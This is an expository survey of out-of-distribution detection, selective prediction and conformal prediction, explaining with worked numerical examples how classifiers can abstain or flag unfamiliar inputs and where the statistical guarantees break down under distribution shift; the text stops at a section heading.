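# Out-of-distribution detection and selective prediction as defenses against unknown unknowns

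## What a model does with inputs it was not built for

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Selective prediction is prediction with the option to abstain. Both address the same weakness of ordinary classifiers, which give an answer for every input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on labeled photographs of cats and dogs. If a picture of an airplane happens to contain features that separate cats from dogs, the network may label it as one of the two with high confidence.

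The cause lies in the last step of the computation. For each picture the network produces one number per class, called a logit: say *a* for cat and *b* for dog. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

p(dog) = exp(b) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

The two fractions add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, and there is no third term for "neither". Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(a) gives p(cat) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)), so only the difference between the logits matters. If the airplane produces logits of 4 and 1, the network assigns "cat" a probability of 95%. Logits of −6 and −9 give the same 95%, although they look like weak evidence for both animals. The most uncertain output possible is an even split, which a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog can also produce.

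Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace the high confidence to the exponential function, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top digit an average probability of 91%. Yet they found that the top probability tends to be lower on strange inputs than on inputs the network classifies correctly. The top probability is misleading if taken at face value, but it carries some information about whether an input is unfamiliar, and much of the later research tries to extract more of that information.

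### Two meanings of "unknown unknown"

Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the phrase "unknown unknowns" famous at a news briefing in February 2002. He described them as "the ones we don't know we don't know", as quoted in the statistics text *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018). AI researchers have since used the phrase for two different things.

One kind of unknown unknown is something the system's designers did not foresee. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) uses the term for the aspects of the world that a system's models leave out, and calls the uncertain quantities that the system represents and can reason about its known unknowns. Dietterich argues that more careful modeling cannot eliminate unknown unknowns, because nobody can list every precondition or consequence of an action. For example, a car engine needs fuel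 and a charged battery to start, but it also needs there to be no potato in the tail pipe. Even if a complete model were possible, it would be a bad idea, because a learned model's error grows with its complexity relative to the amount of training data, and a model of everything would need a vast amount of data. Dietterich concludes that every AI system will have to act on an incomplete picture of the world.

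"Unknown unknown" can also mean a confident mistake. This usage goes back to *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost), whose method paid crowd workers for finding such mistakes. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which all the dogs in the training data are black and all the cats are white or brown. Color alone separates the classes, so a model may learn to use nothing else. Such a model would label a white dog "cat" with high confidence. In this usage, a wrong answer given with low confidence is a known unknown.

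Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, discuss both uses of the term and treat unmodeled aspects of the world as one of several causes of confident errors. The two uses overlap, but a case can fit one and not the other. If the classifier labels the airplane a cat with 52% confidence, the designers failed to foresee the input, but the low confidence gives some warning. Conversely, a team may know that its classifier always mistakes one breed of dog for a cat and release it anyway. An unknown unknown in the full sense is an input that nobody foresaw and that the model gets wrong without signaling doubt. Because no engineer has written a rule for such inputs and the model's confidence does not reveal them, Lakkaraju and colleagues search for these errors using an "oracle", in practice a person who supplies the true label for a limited number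 of inputs.

### What counts as out of distribution

An in-distribution input comes from the same source as the training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates two ways an input can differ from that source. Semantic shift introduces classes for which the model has no label, as when a bicycle appears in front of a driving system that was not trained to recognize bicycles. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when the same system drives at night.

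Semantic shift and covariate shift call for different responses. A model ought to abstain on a new class, because none of its labels is correct, but it could still classify a night scene correctly, and engineers would usually prefer that it did. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2021 survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, reports that most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift for this reason. The survey makes an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a cautious designer may want the model to reject anything that deviates from its training data. The white dog, one of the standard illustrations of an unknown unknown, falls outside the field's main target. Its correct label is "dog", which the model has, so the example is a case of covariate shift, and a detector built to spot new classes would not be expected to flag it.

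Novel inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly differ from it. For the cat-and-dog network, a fox would be near-OOD and a page of handwriting far-OOD. In the first version of the benchmark suite *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD sets also differ obviously in style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) gives examples for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Pictures of bottles or apples count as near-OOD because they too show specific objects, while digits, textures and scenery count as far-OOD. The same paper finds the distinction hard to draw from the labels for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand varied classes.

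A rare input can still be in-distribution. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, points out that blurred pictures, partly hidden objects and members of uncommon classes are hard for a model even though they come from the thin tail of the training distribution. In practice, the distinction is less clear. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, consider a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the detector was designed for, while a rare European sign lies inside them. But if the training set holds only a handful of pictures of the European sign, the model may never learn it, and the car will then misread it. Hodge and colleagues count such a sign as OOD relative to the model, although by the stricter definition it is in-distribution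 and merely rare.

Large pretrained models have changed the definition of out-of-distribution (OOD) again. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) discusses systems built on CLIP, a model pretrained on a very broad range of images and the text that describes them. A user can turn CLIP into a cat-and-dog classifier by typing the two words. CLIP's pretraining data almost certainly included airplanes, so "different from the training data" no longer identifies the inputs this classifier should reject. Researchers instead call an input OOD when it belongs to none of the classes the user listed. This definition is workable, but it depends on what the user asked for and gives little information about which inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

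### Four defenses, and what follows a flag

Each defense computes a number for the input, called the detection score, and compares it with a threshold to accept the input or flag it.

Open-set recognition requires one classifier to sort the known classes accurately and to reject inputs from classes it never saw in training. Yang and colleagues note that the literature calls these "unknown unknown classes". The term is used loosely, because the researchers know these classes in advance. In a typical test, they train the classifier on six of the ten handwritten digits and hold back the other four.

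A model that abstains by confidence withholds its answer when its confidence falls below a threshold. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) trace the idea to work from 1970 and separate two reasons for using it: ambiguity, where the known classes overlap, and novelty, where the input is unlike anything in training. They hold that a classifier which learns only the boundary between classes can support rejection for ambiguity but not for novelty. Hendrycks and Gimpel's results suggest that this is too strict on average. But abstention by confidence cannot catch errors made with confidence above the threshold, which are the errors at issue here.

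Anomaly detectors ignore class labels and model what normal inputs look like, for instance by checking how many training examples are close to a new input. They can flag a picture of an airplane even when the classifier labels it with high confidence. Because they can work without the classifier's output, they may also flag unusual pictures that the classifier would label correctly.

Conformal methods turn any score into a set of possible answers, such as {cat} or {cat, dog}, or into a statistical test, with a guaranteed error rate. The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the order of the data carries no information, so a new case is statistically like the old ones. Unforeseen inputs can break this condition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, a page on a research project, describes a plan to extend conformal prediction to such inputs by using scores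 from anomaly detectors.

After a detector flags an input, the surrounding system can refuse to classify it or defer to a person or another system. A food classifier that receives a selfie, an example from Yang and colleagues, loses nothing by declining to name the dish. In medical diagnosis, deferring to a person is the natural choice if someone has time to review the case. A moving vehicle needs a third option, because refusing to classify the object ahead does not stop the car. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) lists steering toward a safe state alongside human help and abstention. Hodge and colleagues add that engineers must plan for these responses early, since real-time alerts and fallbacks affect the design of the whole system.

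### Measuring a detector

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random in-distribution input gets a higher familiarity score than a random OOD input. Suppose four familiar pictures score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and two novel ones score 0.85 and 0.40. The familiar picture scores higher in all four pairs with the 0.40 picture and in two of the four pairs with the 0.85 picture, so the AUROC is 6/8, or 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

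The definition relies on "a random OOD input", which has no clear meaning. Bitterwolf and colleagues, who assembled a set of novel test images by hand, concede that nobody can sample at random from the concepts that might turn up after deployment. Every reported AUROC therefore depends on which novel inputs someone chose.

AUROC also averages over all possible thresholds, whereas a deployed detector runs at one, and only its false alarms at that threshold have consequences, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) observes in a study of detectors for systems that learn by trial and error. FPR95 uses a single threshold, set so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and measures the share of novel inputs that it also accepts. If the detector accepts 30 of 50 novel pictures at that threshold, its FPR95 is 60%. A lower figure is better. Figures from different papers may not be comparable, because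 *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) reverses the convention and reports the share of familiar inputs that set off an alarm when the detector catches 95% of the novel ones.

Selective prediction is measured by coverage, the share of inputs that the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate on those answers. For example, a model that would make 24 errors on 200 pictures (12%) might, given the option to abstain, answer 160 and get 8 wrong, for a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 5%. Its 40 abstentions would avoid 16 errors but withhold 24 correct answers. Hendrickx and colleagues want the two measures reported together because either is easy to improve at the other's expense. They also note that the evaluation assumes test data representative of the inputs that the model should reject. No one can supply such data for inputs that nobody foresaw.

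### When novel inputs are rare

These figures don't show what share of flags are correct, because that share depends on how common novel inputs are. Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are novel. Its threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, and its FPR95 is 60%.

| | Accepted | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar inputs | 949,050 | 49,950 | 999,000 |
| Novel inputs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
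| All inputs | 949,650 | 50,350 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 400 novel inputs, misses 600 and raises 49,950 false alarms, so only about one in 126 of its flags is correct. At one minute per flag, a person would need about 840 hours to review them all. Reviewing the false alarms can still be useful, since the classifier may have been wrong about some of those familiar inputs too, but a reviewer who finds nothing novel in a hundred consecutive cases will probably become less careful.

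Hendrycks and Gimpel warned of this when they adopted AUROC, which they called less than ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. They also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which accounts for the proportions of the two groups, but only as they occur in the test. The experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* used one novel input for every five familiar ones. In that mixture, the detector in the table, unchanged, would be right about 62% of the times it flagged an input.

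A detector with an FPR95 of zero would catch all 1,000 novel inputs but still raise the 49,950 false alarms, which come from the threshold, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. For half the flags to be right with 400 catches, the detector could raise only 400 false alarms, so its threshold would have to accept 99.96% of familiar inputs. A threshold that lenient would almost certainly let through more novel inputs than the 600 the detector already misses.

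## Guarantees that hold while new data resemble the old

Several methods for choosing the threshold for a confidence or detection score have proven guarantees. Nearly all the proofs assume that new inputs come from the same source as the old ones, and an unforeseen input breaks that assumption. Some of the guarantees still hold after a small or well-understood change in the data. For the others, the mathematics shows fairly precisely what goes wrong.

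### The price of an error and the price of abstaining

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best possible rule for abstaining. Say that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and a rejection costs d. In practice d might be the price of a further medical test or of passing a caller to a customer representative, as Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri suggest in *Learning with Rejection*. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with it goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. Any less probable class would cost more. Rejecting costs d for certain. The system should therefore answer only when

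1 − p ≤ d, which is the same as p ≥ 1 − d.

With d = 0.1, the system answers when the top class has a probability of at least 90%. Suppose it receives 100 pictures with a top probability of 97% and 100 with 80%. Answering all 200 would give an expected loss of 3 + 20 = 23, and rejecting them all would give a loss of 20. The rule answers the first group and rejects the second, for an expected loss of 3 + 10 = 13. It also keeps the selective risk at or below d, because no answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. Cortes and colleagues point out that with two classes there is no reason to reject once d reaches one half, because a coin toss has an expected loss of one half.

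Many users can't say how bad a rejection is compared with an error, for instance because errors harm patients while rejections take up staff time. They can instead limit the selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved that both formulations lead to the same strategy as the one that assigns a loss to each rejection, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected loss and give it only if that loss is below a threshold. (Inputs exactly on the threshold may have to be accepted or rejected at random.) The threshold can be higher than the limit on selective risk, because that limit applies to the average over all answered inputs. If 80 of 100 inputs carry a 1% chance of error and the other 20 a 6% chance, the average is 2%, so a system with a 2%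 limit may answer them all, including the 20 whose chance of error is three times the limit.

The p in Chow's rule is the true probability of the class, but a network supplies only an estimate. The airplane that a cat-and-dog network labels "cat" with 95% confidence passes the 90% threshold, although its true probability of being a cat is zero. Franc and colleagues show that the strategy doesn't need true probabilities and works with any score that ranks inputs from least to most likely to be misclassified. The network's confidence doesn't meet this condition either, because it ranks the airplane as safer than a blurred dog classified with 60% confidence.

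Learning separately when to abstain may work better than thresholding the classifier's own confidence. Cortes and colleagues give a simple case in which thresholding cannot work: the inputs lie on a line, and the ones to reject extend far from the boundary between the classes, where a linear classifier is most confident. They therefore train two functions, one to classify and one to reject. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) train both within a single neural network and report a consistently better trade-off between risk and coverage. However, a rejection function learns from the classifier's errors on the training data, which contain no examples of what nobody foresaw.

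### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied a learner that keeps every rule, or hypothesis, that fits all its training examples. It answers only when all those rules give the same label, so it doesn't need confidence scores.

Suppose weight alone separates cats from dogs, and an animal is a dog if it weighs at least some whole number of kilograms. In the training data, the heaviest cat weighs 5 kilograms and the lightest dog 9, so the cutoff could be 6, 7, 8 or 9. A 12-kilogram animal is a dog under all four cutoffs, so the learner answers "dog". A 7-kilogram animal is a dog under the cutoffs of 6 and 7 but a cat under 8 and 9, so the learner abstains. Since the true cutoff is one of the four, the learner is right whenever all four agree. Its selective risk is therefore zero with certainty,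 and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other strategy with this property can have higher coverage.

The price is the coverage. For a finite collection of |F| candidate rules and m training examples, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner rejects at most a share of inputs proportional to

(|F| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

Doubling the data halves this bound. Infinite collections have no such bound in general. Linear classifiers separate two classes with a straight line or a flat surface, and El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a distribution of inputs for which any linear learner that guarantees zero error must abstain on every input. Some other distributions, such as mixtures of bell curves, allow a coverage guarantee. The strategy is also practical for linear classifiers. The learner adds the new input to the training data once under each label, and abstains if a flat surface can still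 separate the classes both times.

Unusually, the zero-error guarantee doesn't depend on where the new inputs come from. At a new clinic where most animals weigh between 6 and 8 kilograms, the learner will abstain on most of them but make no mistakes. The guarantee does require error-free training labels, because one mislabeled animal can eliminate the true cutoff. It also requires every input to be a cat or a dog. A 600-kilogram cow is above all four cutoffs, so every rule classifies it as a dog, and so does the learner.

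### Certifying the error rate of a trained network

A deep network can represent far too many rules for anyone to check whether all the consistent ones agree. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, start instead from one trained network and certify its selective risk statistically. The user supplies a target risk, a small probability δ that the certificate may be wrong, and a labeled sample for choosing the threshold. The procedure then runs as follows:

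1. Sort the sample by the network's confidence.
2. Try a threshold, and count the accepted cases and the errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true error rate. This is the rate at which a count of errors this low would have a probability of only δ/k, where k is the number of thresholds to try.
4. If b is below the target, try a more lenient threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Halve the search range each time, so that k is about the base-2 logarithm of the sample size.

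Dividing δ by k accounts for the repeated tries. Each try has a chance of at most δ/k of producing a bound that is too low, so the chance that any of them does is at most δ. For example, a sample of 5,000 cases needs 13 tries. If δ is 0.001 and one threshold accepts 1,000 cases without an error, then the bound b on the error rate solves (1 − b)^1000 = 0.001/13, which gives about 0.94%.

As the confidence score, Geifman and El-Yaniv used the top softmax probability. They compared it with a method that switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction many times and measures how much the output varies. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the plain softmax score left an error rate of 10% and the more elaborate method more than 20%. With the softmax score and δ = 0.001, they obtained these results on images that had played no part in choosing the threshold:

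| Images and network | Target risk | Coverage | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 2% | 21% | 1.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one guess | 2% | 26% | 1.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 were standard networks of the time, and CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if the true label is among the network's five best guesses. That row was the headline result in 2017, with an error of at most 2% at 99.9% confidence. The networks are now dated, but the procedure works with any classifier and any score, and a better classifier would answer more inputs.

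The proof assumes that the labeled sample and the future inputs are independent draws from one source. Geifman and El-Yaniv met this assumption by randomly splitting a single set of images in half, using one half to choose the threshold and the other to test it. In deployment, nothing ensures that the assumption holds. Suppose the ImageNet system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 belong to no class it was trained on. It answers 59% of the other 9,900, or 5,841, with about 117 errors. If it also answers 60 of the novel inputs, all of them wrongly, its selective risk is 177/5,901, or 3%, which is one and a half times the certified limit.

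### Prediction sets with a known hit rate

The guarantee of a conformal prediction set concerns how often the set contains the right label. Conformal papers call this frequency "coverage", but that word has a different meaning in selective prediction, so "hit rate" is clearer. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the most common version, split conformal prediction:

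1. Set aside n labeled cases that the model has not trained on, the calibration set.
2. Give each a score s equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true label. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, and let q be the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, put into the set every label whose score would be at most q, that is, every label with a probability of at least 1 − q.

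With 99 calibration cases and an error rate of 10%, the rank in step 3 is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.72, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 28%. A picture with probabilities of 95% for cat and 5% for dog gets the set {cat}, and one with 60% for cat and 40% for dog gets {cat, dog}.

This works because of where the new case can rank among the 99 old ones when all 100 are ordered by the score of their true labels. If the cases are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, leaving ties aside. Its set contains the true label when that label's score is no higher than the 90th smallest old score. This happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90 in 100. In general, the hit rate lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

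The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, the sets would contain random labels, but enough of them to reach the hit rate. A good model produces smaller sets. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that, in practice, the calibration scores have to be representative of the scores that will occur when the system is in use.

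The 90% is also an average over all possible calibration sets. Across sets of 99 cases, the long-run hit rate follows a known distribution with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so a team could easily end up with 86% or 93%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 cases, which typically keeps the hit rate between 88% and 92%.

The 10% error rate does not carry over to the remaining answers if a classifier abstains whenever one of these sets has more than one label. If 1,000 familiar pictures produce 600 sets with one label and 400 sets of {cat, dog}, the two-label sets can't miss. All of the roughly 100 misses therefore fall on the 600 single answers, and the selective risk is about 17%. Guaranteeing a limit on errors among the answers requires a certificate for selective risk, such as the one from Geifman and El-Yaniv.

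### A test for outliers that limits only false alarms

The same ranking argument can test whether an input is familiar at all. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, start from any anomaly detector that gives low scores to strange inputs. They run it on n clean calibration cases and compute for each new input

p = (1 + number of calibration cases that score no higher than the new input) / (n + 1).

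If 3 of 99 calibration cases look at least as strange as a new input, the input's p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. A familiar input is equally likely to land at any rank among the calibration cases, so a system that flags every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less raises false alarms on at most 5% of familiar inputs, whatever detector it uses.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. The p-values of novel inputs can follow any pattern, depending on the detector. A detector that produced random scores would satisfy the guarantee and flag 5% of novel inputs, the same share as familiar ones. A detector that systematically scored novel inputs as more familiar than the training data would also satisfy it, yet catch almost none of them. Angelopoulos and Bates advise choosing a score that separates the clean data from the type of outliers one expects, which is sensible but helps little with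 outliers that nobody expects.

When novel inputs are as rare as in the earlier example, 1,000 among a million, users may want a stricter standard that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are familiar. This is usually done with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of m inputs and finds the largest number j for which the j-th smallest p-value is at most j × r / m, where r is the rate the user will accept. It then flags the j inputs with the smallest p-values. For a million inputs and r = 0.5, flagging 800 of them requires p-values of 0.0004 or less. Since no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(n + 1), this requires at least 2,499 calibration cases. The detector must also score hundreds of novel inputs as stranger than nearly everything in the clean data. Otherwise, the procedure flags few inputs or none, but it still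 controls the false discovery rate.

It was not obvious that this is legitimate, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set and so are not independent. Bates and colleagues proved that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this dependence, but Fisher's method, a standard test for whether a batch contains any outliers, does not. With three new inputs for every calibration case, a Fisher test designed for a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of about 20%.

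The guarantee on the false discovery rate again holds on average over calibration sets, but a company usually has only one. Bates and colleagues therefore also construct more cautious p-values, which are valid for, say, 90% of the users who collect their own calibration data but detect fewer outliers. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) allows the outliers to come from arbitrary and different distributions, but the familiar inputs must still follow the distribution of the calibration data. A new camera that slightly changes every picture can therefore multiply the false alarms, even if no new class has appeared.

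### Right on average, wrong for a group

A 90% hit rate across all inputs can hide a much lower rate for some kind of input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor who tells each patient the range in which a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right often enough for older patients. Each patient wants a range that is right 95% of the time for people exactly like them. Researchers call this conditional coverage.

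Guaranteeing conditional coverage with ranges of useful length requires further assumptions. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that, if the measurements vary continuously, any method that guarantees conditional coverage for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length for nearly all patients. Intuitively, a finite sample contains no second patient with exactly the same measurements, so no amount of data can rule out that this patient responds quite differently from patients with similar measurements.

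A guarantee for sizable groups might be enough. Barber and colleagues ask for an error rate of at most α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall error rate to α × δ. Even if all the errors then fell on one group of share δ, its error rate would be αδ/δ = α. With this method, an error rate of at most 5% in every group of at least 10% would require the doctor's ranges to be right for 99.5% of all patients, and such ranges are typically far too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do essentially better.

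The theorem covers all conceivable groups, but better guarantees are possible when the user names the groups that matter. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the simplest remedy, which is to calibrate separately for each group. This works for groups such as age bands or hospitals. An unforeseen kind of input cannot be named in advance and has no calibration cases of its own, which leaves only the crude method of lowering the overall error rate. To guarantee an error rate of 10% for any group that makes up one input in a thousand, the overall error rate would have to be 0.01%. That takes at least 9,999 calibration cases, and for most classifiers the prediction sets would include nearly every label.

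### Labels missing from the list

A prediction set can contain only labels that the system already has. If those labels are cat and dog, every possible set is wrong for a picture of an airplane, including the empty set. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the next case has a new label with probability u, the hit rate can't exceed 1 − u, however the user sets α. In one of the paper's examples, the system has seen 100 cases and the next has a 50% chance of having a new label, so sets designed to be right 90% of the time are right at most half the time.

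Their remedy is to add a "joker", a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. The set includes it unless the data give enough evidence that the new label is an old one. The evidence comes from a piece of statistics known from counting species: the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is roughly the share of observations whose species has turned up only once. Xie and colleagues turn the estimate into a conformal p-value,

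(M + 1) / (n + 1),

where M is the number of labels that occur exactly once among n cases. In a gallery of 1,000 photographs in which 50 people appear only once, the value is 51/1,001, or about 5%. A refined version also looks at the new photograph and compares it with the pictures of those 50 people, which lets the system leave out the joker more often.

Adding a joker to conformal sets extends their guarantee to classes that the model has never seen. In a test on photographs of 2,000 celebrities with a target hit rate of 80%, ordinary conformal sets fell short when the gallery was small and many faces were new. The sets with the joker reached the target at every gallery size.

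But this works because the gallery has been adding new people all along, and the proof assumes that it will keep adding them at a similar rate. Xie and colleagues state that a new label in their setting comes from the same source as the rest and just hasn't been seen yet. An airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier doesn't meet that condition. With 10,000 training pictures and thousands of each animal, M is zero and the p-value is 1/10,001, whatever the new picture looks like. Unless the user has set aside almost no error budget for new labels, the system drops the joker from every set and returns {cat} for the airplane.

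### Known shifts, slow shifts and small shifts

If someone can describe how the data have changed, the calibration can sometimes be adjusted to match. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a model that reads MRI scans, whose calibration set is half infants and half adults but whose patients are 95% adults. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration score a weight equal to the density of such inputs in the new data divided by their density in the old. Adults get a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 and infants get 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The method then takes the 90% point of the weighted scores, which restores the full guarantee.

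This works only if the user knows the weights, the relation between scan and disease stays the same, and the new inputs resemble some of the old ones. With 99 calibration cases whose weights add up to 99, an input with a weight above 11 leaves the old cases with less than 90% of the total weight, so the method includes every label. That is right for an input unlike the calibration data, but someone must have computed the high weight beforehand. The set also contains only labels the classifier already has, such as cat and dog, so it can't cover an input that belongs to any other class.

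Slow change over time calls for a different weighting, with more weight on recent cases. Angelopoulos and Bates quote a bound for this method, under which the hit rate falls below 1 − α by at most twice the weighted sum of the total variation distances between the source of each old case and the source of the new one. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources without overlap. If a system uses its latest 99 cases with equal weight and each is at a distance of 0.02, a 90% guarantee becomes about 86%. Nobody knows the distances exactly, so engineers choose the window by their sense of how fast things change.

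Several papers from 2026 extend bounds of this kind. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) gives a simple one, in which the guarantee weakens by at most ρ if the new source is within a distance ρ of the calibration source. *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that a language model calibrated on school mathematics stayed above a bound based on the same distance, even on much harder questions. The method in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) needs only unlabeled inputs from the new source. The classifier labels these inputs itself, and the method calibrates on the result. The paper derives a lower limit on the hit rate from the classifier's original error and the size of the shift within each class. On digits and small photographs, the method recovered part of the lost hit rate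 but produced larger sets.

When unforeseen inputs are rare, the simple bound barely weakens, but it doesn't ensure coverage on those inputs. If 1% of inputs are novel and the rest are as before, the total variation distance is at most 0.01, so a 90% guarantee becomes 89%. The sets can miss every novel input without violating it. For large shifts, the bound guarantees little or nothing. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured score shifts of 0.68 to 0.96 in the worst tasks of a COVID-19 case study, using a measure that can't exceed the total variation distance. A shift of 0.68 reduces a 90% guarantee to at most 22%, and a shift of 0.96 leaves no guarantee.

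Adaptive conformal inference drops the assumptions about the source altogether and corrects itself from feedback. After each prediction it learns whether the set contained the true label and adjusts the error rate that it uses for the next one:

new setting = old setting + g × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed and 0 if it did not, and g is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there is one miss for every nine hits. If the setting falls below 0, the sets include every label and cannot miss, so it rises again. If it goes above 1, the sets are empty and must miss, so it falls. Because the setting can never wander far, the average miss rate has to settle at α. Over 10,000 predictions with these values it ends up within one percentage point of 10%, however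 the data behave.

The method needs the true answer soon after every prediction. A temperature forecast can be checked the next day, but a car that misreads an object may never get the true answer, or may get it only through a collision. The guarantee is also an average over time, so the system can miss the first inputs of an unfamiliar kind and make up for them with oversized sets later. Finally, the guarantee depends on a set containing every label never missing, which is true only if the right label is on the list. If airplanes keep arriving at the cat-and-dog classifier, the setting falls below zero and stays there, and the system keeps missing even though every set is {cat, dog}.

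## Proofs about when novel inputs can be detected

A conformal test limits false alarms whatever detection score it uses, but it doesn't ensure that a novel input will get an unusual score. A detector can be guaranteed to catch novel inputs only under assumptions that are hard to check for inputs nobody foresaw.

### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor makes such a network's confidence in one of its classes approach 100%.

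This happens because the network is piecewise linear. As long as the same units are switched on, it only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants. The possible on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Multiplying an input by a growing factor s moves it outward along a straight ray. Each region is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the ray can't leave a region and return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

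In that last region, every logit is a constant plus a multiple of s. Suppose the cat logit is 2s − 1 and the dog logit is 1.5s + 1. The difference is 0.5s − 2, so the probability of "cat" is 50% at s = 4, 95% at s = 10 and 99.97% at s = 20. The difference would stay constant only if the two slopes were exactly equal, which hardly ever happens in a trained network. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, slows the rise in confidence but doesn't stop it, so confidence still passes any abstention threshold below 100% once s is large enough.

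Radial basis function networks behave differently. Each training example contributes to the logits by an amount that shrinks as its distance from the input grows. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, and Hein and colleagues show that each of the K classes then gets a probability close to 1/K.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. To see how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8. After they clipped the pixel values to the permitted range, the network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the images. Training the network to be uncertain about noise, including noise altered to raise its confidence, reduced this share to 3%. But its average confidence on photographs from CIFAR-100, which show other kinds of objects, stayed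 at 76%.

### Learning from familiar inputs alone

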